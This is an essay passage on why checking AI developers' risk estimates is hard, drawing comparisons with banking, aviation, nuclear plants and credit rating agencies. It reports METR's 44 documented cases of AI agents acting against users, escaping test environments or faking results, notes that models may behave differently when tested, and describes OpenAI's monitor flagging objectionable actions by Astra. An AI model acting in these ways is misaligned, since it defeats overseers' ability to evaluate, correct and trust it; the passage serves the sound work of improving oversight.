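AI developers and their evaluators face incentives similar to those in older industries. Developers gain from favourable risk estimates, as aircraft makers do, and evaluators need the developers' goodwill, as rating agencies needed that of issuers. But the methods for checking estimates in those industries depend on things that AI largely lacks.

AI developers can't test their risk estimates against actual outcomes as banks do every trading day, because no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the thresholds describe. Lesser incidents can supply some of the missing evidence, as gas leaks do for offshore platforms. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and it wants developers to track such cases systematically. But companies would have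 to report all of them, and near misses easily go unreported, as they did at Texas City and Japan's nuclear plants.

Models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. By May 2026 Anthropic was releasing a new model about every six weeks, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*. METR's review of the risk report on Opus 4.6 took about seven weeks, and by the end Anthropic had a more capable model that the review didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. Unlike a bridge or boiler, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test.

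Few people are available to check AI developers' assessments of their own models. One organization, METR, has reviewed work by OpenAI and Anthropic and has also studied the internal models of Google and Meta. If METR fell out with one of these companies, both the company and the public would have few alternatives of similar standing. AI evaluators also lack a track record comparable to that of the three big credit rating agencies, which anyone could judge against decades of defaults.

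Developers could start publishing records that compare their predictions with what their models go on to do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 coding tasks from the company's past work and counted how often it did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases, or about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the work Astra does for its staff, so it could publish the actual rate beside the predicted one. Both figures would still come from OpenAI's own monitor, so an outside evaluator would need to read a random sample of the tasks to find out what the monitor misses.
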